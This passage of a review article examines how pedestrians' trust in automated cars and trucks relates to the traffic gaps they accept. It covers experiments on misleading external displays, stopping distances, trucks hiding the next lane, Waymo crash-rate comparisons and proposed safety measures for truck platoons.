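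The experiment suggests that pedestrians respond to how likely a vehicle is to stop, whether or not a human is driving it. Trust could still matter on a real street, where pedestrians have to estimate that likelihood themselves. Şahin and colleagues contrast their results with a virtual reality study in which 180 people waited longer when the traffic included automated vehicles. They suggest that their own participants behaved differently because the briefing gave them a firm expectation, removing the uncertainty of meeting something new.

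Every automated car in the experiment yielded as promised, so the results can't show how people would respond to one that sometimes didn't. Şahin and colleagues recommend testing that next. If people crossed equally often in front of automated and human-driven cars that each stopped half the time, it would be much harder to argue that automation itself changes the gap people accept.

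## How do experience and vehicle signals change trust and crossing?

In the pizza delivery experiment, the researchers told participants how the automated cars would behave. On an ordinary street, people have to work that out from the cars they meet and from any lights or text the cars show.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the vehicle performs. Experience alone calibrates trust very slowly. If a car fails to yield with probability f, the chance of meeting n cars that all yield is (1 − f)^n, which falls below 5% after about 3 ÷ f encounters. With the invented payoffs in the previous section, walking out made sense only if the car would yield more than 99.8% of the time. A pedestrian would need about 1,500 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident of that, which would take about two years at two such cars a day.

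Pedestrians' behavior also affects what they learn. Someone who always lets the car pass never finds out whether it would have stopped, so distrust can last for years without being corrected. People who step out do find out, but any overtrust lasts until a car fails to stop.

### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) took 33 people to a zebra crossing without traffic signals for *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*. The crossing was about 15 m long, and commercial robotaxis drove through it among buses, trucks and human-driven cars. The robotaxi company Pony AI supplied an extra car that drove through repeatedly, with a safety driver who never intervened. Participants crossed as often as they safely could for 20 minutes, and rated their trust in automated vehicles before and after.

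The researchers report that trust rose significantly. In their final model, however, the before-and-after effect is not significant (p = 0.2), but its interaction with receptivity is (p = 0.01). Receptivity here is one part of Deb and colleagues' scale, which covers matters such as feeling safe when crossing in front of automated vehicles. Each extra point of receptivity was associated with 0.69 points more trust before the session and 0.82 points more after it.

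The p-value of 0.2 for time doesn't show that trust stayed the same. Because the model includes an interaction, the p-value applies to someone with a receptivity score of zero, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. If the researchers centred the scores first, it applies to the average participant, and the average rise is in doubt. The size of the rise is also unclear, because the paper gives a time coefficient of −0.56 without stating the direction of the comparison. For someone with a receptivity score of 5, trust could have risen by about 1.2 points or by only 0.1. The published interaction coefficient (−0.31, with a standard error of 0.34) is inconsistent with both the two slopes and its own p-value.

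Participants also answered the receptivity questions after crossing, along with the second trust questionnaire. Anyone pleased with the session would probably have scored high on both, which could explain why receptivity was more closely related to trust after the session than before it. No comparison group answered the trust questions twice without crossing in between.

People who described themselves as error-prone pedestrians trusted the cars more, by 0.09 points for each point on the error scale. People who reported less considerate behaviour also trusted them slightly more. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the cars always responding safely to participants' errors, so people who misjudged a gap or crossed without looking saw that the cars were reliable. Polite pedestrians who let the cars go first had fewer such experiences.

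If that is right, trust should have risen more among error-prone people during the session. The final model contains no such difference, so error-prone people trusted the cars more than others did by the same amount before and after the session. Some participants may have learned the lesson earlier, since they all lived near the site, although Chang and colleagues assume they had no previous experience of the cars. Error-prone people may also worry less about traffic. In the truck survey, those who reported more errors saw much less risk in crossing.

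A drone filmed the whole session, but the researchers don't report the gaps people accepted, so the study can't show whether more trust led anyone to accept a shorter one.

### A second session

*Over time and under pressure* (2026) describes a Coventry University experiment on how crossing changes with practice. In virtual reality, 30 people encountered an automated car or lorry that was 40 m or 80 m away, coming uphill or downhill, in sunny or misty weather. In their second session, they set off 31% earlier than in the first and looked at the vehicle 59% less. They also had 56% fewer skin conductance responses, brief increases in sweating that accompany arousal and that the researchers associate with perceived risk.

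Setting off earlier is different from accepting a shorter gap. When a car keeps its speed, a quicker start leaves a larger safety margin, so practice may have made the crossings safer in that respect. When a car is about to yield, setting off earlier means relying on it before it has slowed much. Looking less is risky in both cases, because a pedestrian who isn't watching can't react if the car does something unexpected. The researchers recommend that early designs concentrate on building trust, but these participants became less watchful after a single session.

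Growing trust is only one possible reason for the change. Skin responses to almost anything fade with repetition, and people get used to wearing a headset. A comparison with human-driven vehicles could show how much of the change was specific to automation. Participants under time pressure looked at the vehicle 91% less than those who were not. In a companion paper, *'I did it because…'* (2026), participants watched recordings of their own crossings and explained their decisions, and the researchers identified gaps in how the vehicles communicated.

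### When a display is wrong

External displays are meant to fill such gaps. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when people get used to a reliable display and it then fails. (The term in the title, often shortened to eHMI, is the research name for an external display.)

Sixty students and university staff aged 18 to 35 each completed 50 trials in the Leeds walk-in simulator. In every trial, an automated car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h towards a single lane 4.19 m wide. The car had a thick band of white light that could pulse to show it was yielding. The consent form stated that a car with its light on was yielding, and that a car with its light off might or might not yield.

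The trials came in blocks of 12. In each block, the car stopped with its light on six times, stopped with its light off twice, and drove past with its light off four times. For half the participants, the light came on 1 s before the car started to brake, and for the others 1 s after. The first failure came after three blocks, when the light came on with the car 38 m away but the car didn't slow down. A fourth normal block followed, and then a second failure. After every trial, participants rated the risk and their trust in the vehicle from 1 to 10.

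| Trials | What happened with the light on | People on the road as the car passed | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–36 | car yielded, 18 times | not applicable | less risk and more trust than when the car yielded with its light off |
| 37 | car drove on | 19 of 53 (36%) | average risk 7.8 to 8.9, average trust 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 38–49 | car yielded, 6 times | not applicable | mostly recovered at once, but the early-light group saw more risk and had less trust than before trial 37 |
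| 50 | car drove on | 5 of 53 (9%) | within the same ranges as in trial 37 |

At 48 km/h, a car 38 m away arrives in 2.8 s. Crossing the lane at a normal walking pace of 1.2 m/s takes 3.5 s, so a participant who followed the light at that pace could not get across in time. Some participants stepped out, then stepped back when they noticed the car wasn't slowing, so the share who first acted on the light was probably higher than 36%.

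The light clearly caused this. Before the first failure, the same 53 people were on the road in front of a non-yielding car in only 4 of 636 trials. That figure is low partly because the researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of non-yielding cars, behavior they considered unrealistic.

During the first failure, 9 of the 25 people used to the late light were on the road, as were 10 of the 28 used to the early light. The researchers had expected the early light to mislead more people, because the late light came on only when the car was already braking. People came to rely on the light even when it added little to what they could see from the car's movement.

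In the second failure, all five people on the road were in the late-light group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). Kaleefathullah and colleagues speculate that people in the early-light group had learned to use the extra second to check whether the car was slowing, while the late light left no time for that. This explanation is based on five people.

Before the first failure, participants had seen the light work in all 18 trials. By the formula above, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 15%, so experience alone hardly justified stepping out. Participants had also been told what the light meant, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of experience. After the first failure, the light had been wrong in 1 of 19 trials, or about 5%. Trust recovered almost immediately, although a 5% failure rate is 25 times what the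 invented payoffs would allow. That would be serious overtrust on a real road, but a collision in the simulator had no consequences for participants.

According to the researchers, a working display could mislead a pedestrian in the same way if the car were signalling that it was yielding to another person further down the road. Emergency braking would prevent some of the resulting collisions. A car travelling at 48 km/h that took half a second to react and braked at 8 m/s² would need about 18 m to stop. It could therefore stop for anyone who stepped out within 1.5 s of the light coming on, provided it detected them.

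An accurate signal can also mislead people when there are several lanes. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual street while automated cars approached in two lanes, with only one lane yielding. The cars showed advice ("Walk" or "Stop"), a description of what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or nothing. Participants misjudged crossings mainly when the signal came from a yielding car in the lane they were not about to enter. Advice misled them more often than descriptions did, although descriptions took more of their attention. The researchers identified misjudgements by unusually short looks and waits, so they may have counted some people who were simply confident.

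### Displays that grade the gap

Displays can also give pedestrians information about vehicles that won't stop. *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025) tested coloured lights that show how soon each vehicle will arrive. The light is green when the vehicle is at least 5.1 s away, yellow from 5.1 s to 3.7 s, and red below 3.7 s.

The 24 participants, whose average age was 20, watched a video of cars passing in the near lane at 30 or 36 km/h while the far lane stayed empty. The gaps ranged from 2 to 6 s in random order, and participants pressed a key whenever they would cross. They knew that no car would slow down. They also counted high-pitched tones, a task used to measure mental workload. Half the participants saw only automated cars with displays, and for the other half only 50% of the cars had them. The table compares five reduced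 versions of the display with the full three-colour version.

| Colours used | All cars had displays | Half the cars had displays (cars with displays only) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Yellow | crossed more, less sensitive to gap size | crossed less, less sensitive to gap size |
| Red | crossed more, less sensitive to gap size | borderline loss of sensitivity to gap size |
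| Green and yellow | crossed more | less sensitive to gap size |
| Yellow and red | crossed more, less sensitive to gap size | less sensitive to gap size |

The three-colour display was among the best at making people sensitive to gap size, so that they rejected short gaps and accepted long ones. The green light alone did about as well. Several participants couldn't tell whether yellow meant safe or dangerous. With only a green light, people could decide early and treat its switching off as a sign to wait.

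The three-colour display can turn red while a pedestrian is still crossing. In a 5.5 s gap, the light starts green, turns yellow after 0.4 s and turns red after 1.8 s. A pedestrian who set off at once at 1.2 m/s would be 2.2 m into a 3.5 m lane when it turned red. Participants complained about the rapid changes. Among those who saw displays on every car, a third ranked this version first and another third ranked it last.

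The same thresholds also don't suit all walking speeds. A person who sets off at the last moment of green has a safety margin of 2.2 s when walking at 1.2 m/s but only 0.7 s at 0.8 m/s. If the slower person set off late in the yellow phase, they would still be in the lane when the car arrived.

The study's main weakness is that nobody judged the same traffic without displays, so it can't show that even the best display was better than no display. Only 12 and 11 people provided usable data in the two halves of the experiment, and the overall evidence that the display affected sensitivity to gap size was modest (p = 0.044 and p = 0.039).

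Displays on some vehicles can also change how people cross in front of vehicles without them. In their literature review for the truck survey, Ye and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues in which people crossed earlier and felt safer in front of automated vehicles with displays. When only some of the vehicles had displays, people became more cautious in front of those without. The risk-warning study cites an earlier experiment that found the opposite, with people making less safe decisions in front of vehicles without displays. The results might differ because of what the signals meant. A car without a light seems unlikely to stop if the light means yielding, but may seem safe if a red light means danger.

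### Braking as a signal

Pedestrians can also learn what a car will do by watching it slow down. Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022) studied this with 20 younger people (average age 25) and 20 older people (average age 67.5). Wearing a headset, participants watched a stream of vehicles pass, followed by an automated car that stopped for them. The car braked in one of four ways: evenly, hard then gently, gently then hard, or in an emergency stop over 8 m. It stopped 5 m or 2 m away. Participants rated the safety of each stop from 0 to 100 but did not cross.

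Both age groups considered it safer for the car to stop 5 m away than 2 m away. Older people rated the same manoeuvres as safer from the pavement than from inside the car, while younger people gave similar ratings from both positions. The researchers then added a display that projected an amber crosswalk onto the road while the car was braking and a green one after it had stopped. With the display, older people's ratings became similar to younger people's. The researchers interpret this as better judgement among the older group, which assumes that the younger group's ratings were the right standard.

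Gentle braking is hard to see at first. In the Leeds experiment, a car that started braking 33 m away slowed by about 3 m/s every second. After one second it was only 1.5 m further from the pedestrian than a car that hadn't braked, and after two seconds the difference was 6 m. Braking twice as hard at the start would double both differences. Bellet and colleagues therefore included a car that brakes hard and then gently, because this might help pedestrians notice sooner that it is yielding.

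A vehicle's movement still seems to influence people more than displays do. In a virtual reality experiment by Alam, Dey and colleagues, 50 people stood at the kerb beside another pedestrian while an automated vehicle approached, with or without a display. The vehicle's behaviour had the largest effect on how safe it seemed to cross. People in the treadmill experiment also trusted cars less when they considered the driving aggressive, and people rated the Chemnitz shuttle as slightly less safe when it went faster.

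### Displays or movement?

The best argument for displays is that they save time. In the Leeds experiment, people entered the road earlier when a yielding car had its light on, and earlier still when the light came on before the car braked. In Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, 153 people answered questions online about crossing in front of fully automated vehicles. They said they would cross earlier and more confidently with displays, and reported more trust and feeling safer. In an experiment with 18 people, Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, also found that displays increased trust and perceived safety.

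Higher trust, which these studies treat as a benefit, is one only if the vehicle is trustworthy. It would be better to test whether people follow a display when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, but few researchers have done so. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications, 563 of them mainly about displays. Only 14 examined problems such as malfunctions, misleading signals and overtrust, 13 examined familiarity or repeated exposure, and 10 involved real deployments or tests on roads. According to the review, researchers still disagree about whether displays are necessary. Results from virtual reality studies tend to favour displays, while results from studies with physical prototypes or hidden drivers are more mixed.

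Waymo has tried a display on the roof of its robotaxis, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. Most automated vehicles in China seem to have no dedicated display, although the robotaxis in Chang and colleagues' study had a roof light showing that they were in automated mode. Lights like these show that a vehicle is driving itself but not what it will do next, so pedestrians still have to watch how it moves.

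Roadside signals may avoid the problem of conflicting messages from several cars. In the survey of 731 people, Bonneviot and colleagues compared lights on the car, an animated driver on the windscreen, and connected poles every 5 m along the road with signals for both pedestrians and vehicles. The poles improved the overall crossing experience the most. But participants only imagined the crossings, and a city would have to install the poles along its streets.

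Displays may help pedestrians choose gaps in a stream of cars that won't stop, at least when every car has one. The risk-warning study cites earlier experiments in which low-risk signals, high-risk signals or all three levels together improved crossing decisions when every car had a display. The benefit is less certain in mixed traffic, where people may misread the cars without displays. Displays could also help when a car is yielding slowly and a pedestrian would otherwise look to the driver for confirmation. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) notes that basic messages can make overtrust worse, and that the vehicle's movement communicates best when it agrees with the display. The study tested ways for a car to show how confident it is in its decision to yield.

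A simpler safeguard would be to let the light come on only while the car is braking. That would prevent the failure in the Leeds experiment, where the light came on in a car that kept its speed. The light would still come on when the car was slowing for someone else, so pedestrians would have to keep watching the car until it stopped.

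## What do the accepted gaps mean for road safety?

Two groups of pedestrians can accept the same average gap but face very different levels of danger. Crossing the single lane in the worked example takes 2.9 s, so if everyone in one group accepts 5 s, they all have time to cross. If a tenth of the other group accept 2 s and the rest accept 5.33 s, the average is still 5 s, but one person in ten is in the lane when the next vehicle is due. The danger comes from the shortest gaps, where avoiding a collision depends on whether the vehicle can stop.

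### Stopping in time

A vehicle that detects someone in its path keeps its speed while its software reacts, then slows down. If it brakes evenly,

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a car and a truck are both travelling at 50 km/h and take half a second to react. Each covers 7 m before the brakes act. The car, braking at 6 m/s², then needs another 16 m, so it stops in 23 m. The truck, braking at 4 m/s², stops in 31 m. If a pedestrian steps out 2 s ahead of either vehicle, it is 28 m away. The car stops with 5 m to spare, but the truck reaches the crossing point after 2.7 s, still travelling at 18 km/h. By then, a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s has just cleared the far side of a truck 2.8 m wide, but the truck hits a pedestrian walking at 0.9 m/s.

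Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the shortest time to arrival at which the vehicle can still stop.

| Vehicle | Speed | Stopping distance | Distance covered in 2 s | Shortest time to arrival at which it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50 km/h | 23 m | 28 m | 1.7 s |
| Truck | 50 km/h | 31 m | 28 m | 2.2 s |
| Car | 30 km/h | 10 m | 17 m | 1.2 s |
| Truck | 30 km/h | 13 m | 17 m | 1.5 s |
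| Truck | 20 km/h | 7 m | 11 m | 1.2 s |

With a truck approaching at 50 km/h, a pedestrian who steps out more than 2.9 s ahead of it and walks at 1.2 m/s gets across whatever the truck does. Between 2.9 s and 2.2 s, the truck has to brake, and it can stop in time. Below 2.2 s it can't, although braking gives the pedestrian a little more time and reduces the force of an impact. Trust in the truck's brakes is therefore justified only within a range of about 0.7 s, compared with 1.2 s for the car. Slow walkers depend on the brakes much more, since some can't clear the lane even in a 4 s gap.

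### Could a tenth of a second matter?

In the truck survey, an increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with an accepted gap about 0.11 s shorter. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 1.5 m in that time, which makes no difference to someone crossing in a 5 s gap. But if a truck could only just have stopped in time, losing that 1.5 m means it reaches the crossing point at about 13 km/h. A car in the same position arrives at about 15 km/h. A pedestrian still in the way, perhaps because they hesitated, would be hurt.

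A small shift in the average gap also changes the number of very short gaps by a larger proportion. Suppose accepted gaps follow a bell curve with the survey's mean and standard deviation, rounded to whole seconds. About 9.8% of people then take 3 s or less, close to the 10.1% in the survey. Moving the curve down by 0.11 s raises that share to 11.2%. In this example, a 2% fall in the average gap leads to about 14% more people taking gaps of 3 s or less, or 14 more in every 1,000.

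This calculation assumes that trust shortens everyone's gap equally. The same average would result if one person in twenty took a gap 2.2 s shorter and nobody else changed, which would be far more dangerous. It would also result if trust shortened only the long gaps of cautious people, which would be harmless. Ye and colleagues estimated a single coefficient for the whole sample, so their result can't show which case is true. Only 61 of their participants took 3 s or less. In a group that small, a difference in trust would be detectable only if it were at least about 0.4 of a standard deviation, more than twice what a uniform effect would produce.

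The survey's trucks also drove at only 20 km/h, slow enough to stop for someone 1.2 s away. Accepting the same gaps would be more dangerous at 50 km/h.

### A truck that hides the next lane

A pedestrian can judge the gap in front of a truck correctly and still walk into the path of a car that the truck was hiding. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 people aged 20 to 29, who wore headsets and used a handheld controller to cross a one-way road with two lanes.

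Two automated vehicles, 5 m apart, approached in the near lane at 50 km/h, began to brake 23 m away and stopped before the crossing path. They were either trucks 4.1 m high or passenger cars 1.5 m high. In the far lane, an automated car approached at 50 km/h and either stopped or drove on, and a message on its roof and side showed which it would do. The researchers also varied the weather, which made eight combinations. Each participant completed all eight, plus three trials with warnings, in random order, and rated the risk in each lane from 1 to 10 after every trial.

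The braking distances come from a Chinese vehicle standard. From 50 km/h, a car took 11 m to stop on a dry road and a truck took 18 m, or 22 m in rain. These trucks brake better than the one in the example above. With half a second of reaction time added, they would stop in time on a dry road for someone who stepped out 2 s ahead, but in rain they would need 29 m and have only 28 m.

The researchers measured the danger from a car in the far lane by the pedestrian's time advantage, which is the car's time to reach the point where their paths cross minus the pedestrian's time to reach it. They used the smallest value while both were within 2.5 s of that point. Trucks in the near lane reduced this advantage by 1.49 s compared with cars (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.83 s). Given the overall average of 1.43 s, the advantage was about 2.2 s with cars in the near lane and 0.7 s with trucks.

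People reached the far lane about 1 s later when the near vehicles were trucks, and each second of delay went with 0.4 s less advantage. The delay accounts for 27% of the loss. The researchers attribute the other 73% to the blocked view, but that share includes everything the delay doesn't explain. Trucks also braked differently and frightened people more, and the experiment never changed the view while keeping the vehicle the same. The virtual trucks were 4 m wide, compared with 2.8 m in the truck survey, so they may have blocked more of the view than real trucks would.

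A blocked view could easily have an effect this large. Suppose a pedestrian walks past a stopped truck 2.8 m wide while a car 1.8 m wide approaches in the next lane. If both lanes are 3.5 m wide and both vehicles are in the middle of their lanes, the pedestrian has 1.2 m to walk from the truck's far edge to the car's path, which takes 1 s at 1.2 m/s. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 14 m away when it first detects the pedestrian at that edge, it arrives just as they step in front of it. It needs 23 m to stop. Neither of them has made an unusual mistake, though the pedestrian could have paused to look and the car could have slowed down beside the truck.

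The participants did not fully allow for this danger. Trucks raised the perceived risk of the near lane by 3.0 points but that of the far lane, where the time advantage shrank, by only 1.0. The researchers also report that people kept a larger margin from the trucks themselves than from cars, which they attribute to greater caution. That finding is unreliable because of the index they used. Under its published formula, someone who gets out of the way 0.1 s before the vehicle would have arrived gets a safer score than someone who does so 5 s before, and weaker brakes also produce a safer score.

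The warning trials all used the worst combination, with trucks, rain and a hidden car that didn't yield.

| Warning | Change in perceived risk, far lane | Change in time advantage, far lane | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Caution blind spot" on the truck | +0.30 | not significant | waited 1.2 s longer and looked at the near vehicle 0.6 s longer |
| The same words projected on the road ahead of the hidden car | +0.87 | +0.26 s | looked at the near vehicle 1.0 s less |
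| Three-second alarm in the headset | +0.46 | not significant | not significant |

Every warning made the crossing seem riskier, but only the projection was followed by a larger time margin. In the proposed chain, pedestrians who perceive more risk choose safer gaps. The alarm and the words on the truck raised perceived risk without measurably improving safety, probably because they didn't show people where the danger was. The projection restored only about a sixth of the time margin lost because of the trucks, and it works only if the hidden car carries the projector.

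### The crash record

Real crashes are a useful check on experiments because the pedestrians involved were in real danger. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, because few other operators publish how far their vehicles drive. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crash rate over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes in the areas where the cars operate. According to *New Study*, Waymo's summary of the paper, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, regardless of who was at fault.

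Waymo has since updated the comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is between about 84% and 97% if the figure of 93 is right.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Only one Waymo crash involved a pedestrian,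 compared with about four expected at the human rate. The confidence interval for pedestrian crashes runs from 97% fewer to 69% more, so the study can't show a difference for pedestrians.

The two comparisons also use different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's figure of 93 corresponds to 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, about four times the institute's 0.08 pedestrian crashes per million miles. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense. The institute uses police reports from whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figures include Oakland. The table applies both rates to Waymo's latest mileage.

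| Human rate | Expected over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Waymo's benchmark without the allowance for unreported crashes | about 63 | 7 | about 89% |
| Rate from the institute's data | about 23 | 7 | about 69% |

The last row is a rough calculation because the two sources define a pedestrian crash differently. It probably understates the reduction, since Waymo's seven crashes include minor alleged injuries that might never have been reported to the police. The size of the benefit depends on the comparison group, but the benefit would disappear only if the human crash rate were much lower than either group's.

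Critics also question the data. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The companies also write the crash narratives, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives had passages blacked out.

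*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) tested how much the companies' wording matters by having a language model read their crash narratives. The coded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Jang also found that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injure someone, because fewer people are there to be hurt. This explanation applies much less to pedestrians, who are outside the car whether or not it carries a passenger.

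### Why crash totals can't isolate the accepted gap

Crash counts depend heavily on how much the vehicles drive. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. But a rate per mile doesn't reveal which gaps pedestrians took either, because it combines several things:

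pedestrian crashes per mile = pedestrians met per mile × share who step out too close × share of those whom the vehicle fails to avoid

If people step out too close in front of Waymo's cars as often as in front of others, its 7 crashes against 93 mean that its cars fail to avoid them about one thirteenth as often. If people step out too close twice as often, the same total means that the cars fail to avoid them about one twenty-seventh as often. Pedestrians could therefore have become much bolder without changing the crash record, so a low crash rate can't rule out the shorter gaps that theories of risk compensation predict.

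Short gaps can also lead to crashes that aren't counted as pedestrian crashes. If a robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian and the car behind runs into it, Teoh and colleagues count a rear-end crash. They found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, although that result just misses statistical significance. So there is no sign yet that hard braking for pedestrians causes many extra crashes.

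We may learn little about accepted gaps even from a recorded pedestrian crash. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues found 39 crashes involving pedestrians and judged 33 of them too minor to report to the police. In four of the other six, the automated vehicle did not strike the pedestrian, which can happen when a person walks into the side of a car or another vehicle is involved. In a 2023 case, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise, and the robotaxi then dragged the person. That crash did not result from the pedestrian accepting a gap in front of the robotaxi.

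Finally, this record comes from cars on city streets. It doesn't cover automated trucks, and certainly not platoons, whose stopping distances are longer.

### Robotaxis at the crosswalk

A car can fail to yield to pedestrians without hitting one. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a column by Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post*, who filmed himself stepping onto a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. In one week, more than a dozen Waymo cars drove past without stopping. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

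This evidence comes from one person at one crosswalk two years ago, with no count of the cars that did stop and no comparison with human drivers. It still matters for trust because the crossing game required a pedestrian to be more than 99.8% sure that a car would yield, and even a few failures at one crosswalk show that such confidence would be overtrust.

Predicting who will cross may also give pedestrians a misleading idea of how automated vehicles behave. If the software stops for people who stride out but drives past those who hesitate, cautious pedestrians will learn that the cars don't yield, while bold ones will learn that they do and have a reason to accept ever shorter gaps. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it would be worth testing before assuming that people's trust becomes more accurate with experience.

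Some people step out on purpose to make an automated vehicle stop. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a clip from September 2026 in which a man hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, and it stopped again each time he ran alongside and repeated the trick. A Jeep got stuck behind the robotaxi and had to change lanes. The clip shows that this behavior can endanger someone else, here the driver behind, but one clip can't show how common it is, and people who play tricks for a camera aren't typical pedestrians.

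Automated vehicles do not always stop. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### Would the proposed measures help?

Ye and colleagues recommend five main measures for truck platoons: short gaps between the trucks, external signals, separate crossings, public education and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. Their results support some of these better than others.

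The survey paper suggests keeping trucks close together on main roads, because 99.18% of participants rejected a 2 s gap. The other 0.82% were five people, and the true share could be between about 0.3% and 1.9%. If the survey's figures are headways, the rejected gap was only 0.3 s of clear road. A clear gap of 2 s would correspond to a headway of 3.7 s, which roughly a fifth of participants would have accepted. The recommendation could therefore fail badly if an engineer took the 2 s to mean clear road.

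Closer spacing also makes the collision worse for the rare person who steps between the trucks. With trucks 10 m apart at 50 km/h, the next truck would still be moving at about 47 km/h when it hit them. Short gaps are therefore safe only if almost nobody enters them, and that depends on how long people have to wait. Nine trucks like those in the survey, spaced 10 m apart, take 12 s to pass at 50 km/h but 30 s at 20 km/h. Limiting the number of trucks in a platoon would keep the wait short.

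**External signals.** Ye and colleagues expect lights or sounds to make pedestrians more confident and reduce the risk they perceive. But in their model, people who perceive less risk accept shorter gaps. Reassurance would be useful if the trucks were about to stop, but people should be more careful when a platoon keeps moving. A signal that more trucks are following would make them more careful. It would have to be accurate, because people readily follow a display that is wrong, and the occlusion experiment suggests that a general alarm isn't enough.

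**Separate crossings.** A bridge or underpass removes the gap decision, so it works whatever people believe about automated trucks. Getting people to use it is difficult, though. In Izmir, Alver and Onelcin observed pedestrians crossing through traffic at places that had an overpass. Stairs and detours are hardest for the slow walkers who need the protection most. A bridge or underpass is still the best of the five options where many people have to cross a busy freight route.

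**Education.** The researchers want courses and virtual reality training to explain how automated trucks work and to increase trust in them. But in their model, pedestrians whose understanding of automated driving is one standard deviation higher have more trust and accept gaps about 0.07 s shorter. If those links are causal, a successful campaign would slightly shorten gaps. On the bell curve used above, about 9 more people in every 1,000 would accept a gap of 3 s or less. This effect is small, but it runs against the campaign's purpose.

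Education doesn't have to raise trust, though. A lesson could teach that a truck at 50 km/h needs about 31 m to stop, that it needs more in rain, and that a stopped truck may hide a moving car. People would then understand the vehicles better and have good reason to wait. Ye and colleagues also propose training for pedestrians who often make errors or behave aggressively. That fits their results better, because errors were linked to shorter gaps about twice as strongly as trust was. A survey can't show whether a course would change such habits.

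Ye and colleagues call for strict action against jaywalking in front of automated trucks because people who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps. The survey links rule-breaking to shorter gaps, but it doesn't show that fines would change either. Its virtual road also had no marked crossing, so a ban on jaywalking would have left participants with nowhere to cross. Enforcement makes sense only where there is a legal crossing within a reasonable walk.

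None of the five measures changes how fast the trucks go, but Ye and colleagues' occlusion paper recommends lower approach speeds and earlier braking for automated trucks in rain and near crossings without signals. Pedestrians tend to leave longer time gaps in front of slower vehicles, which also stop in a shorter distance. At 30 km/h, the truck that couldn't stop for a pedestrian 2 s away would stop in 13 m, with almost 4 m to spare.
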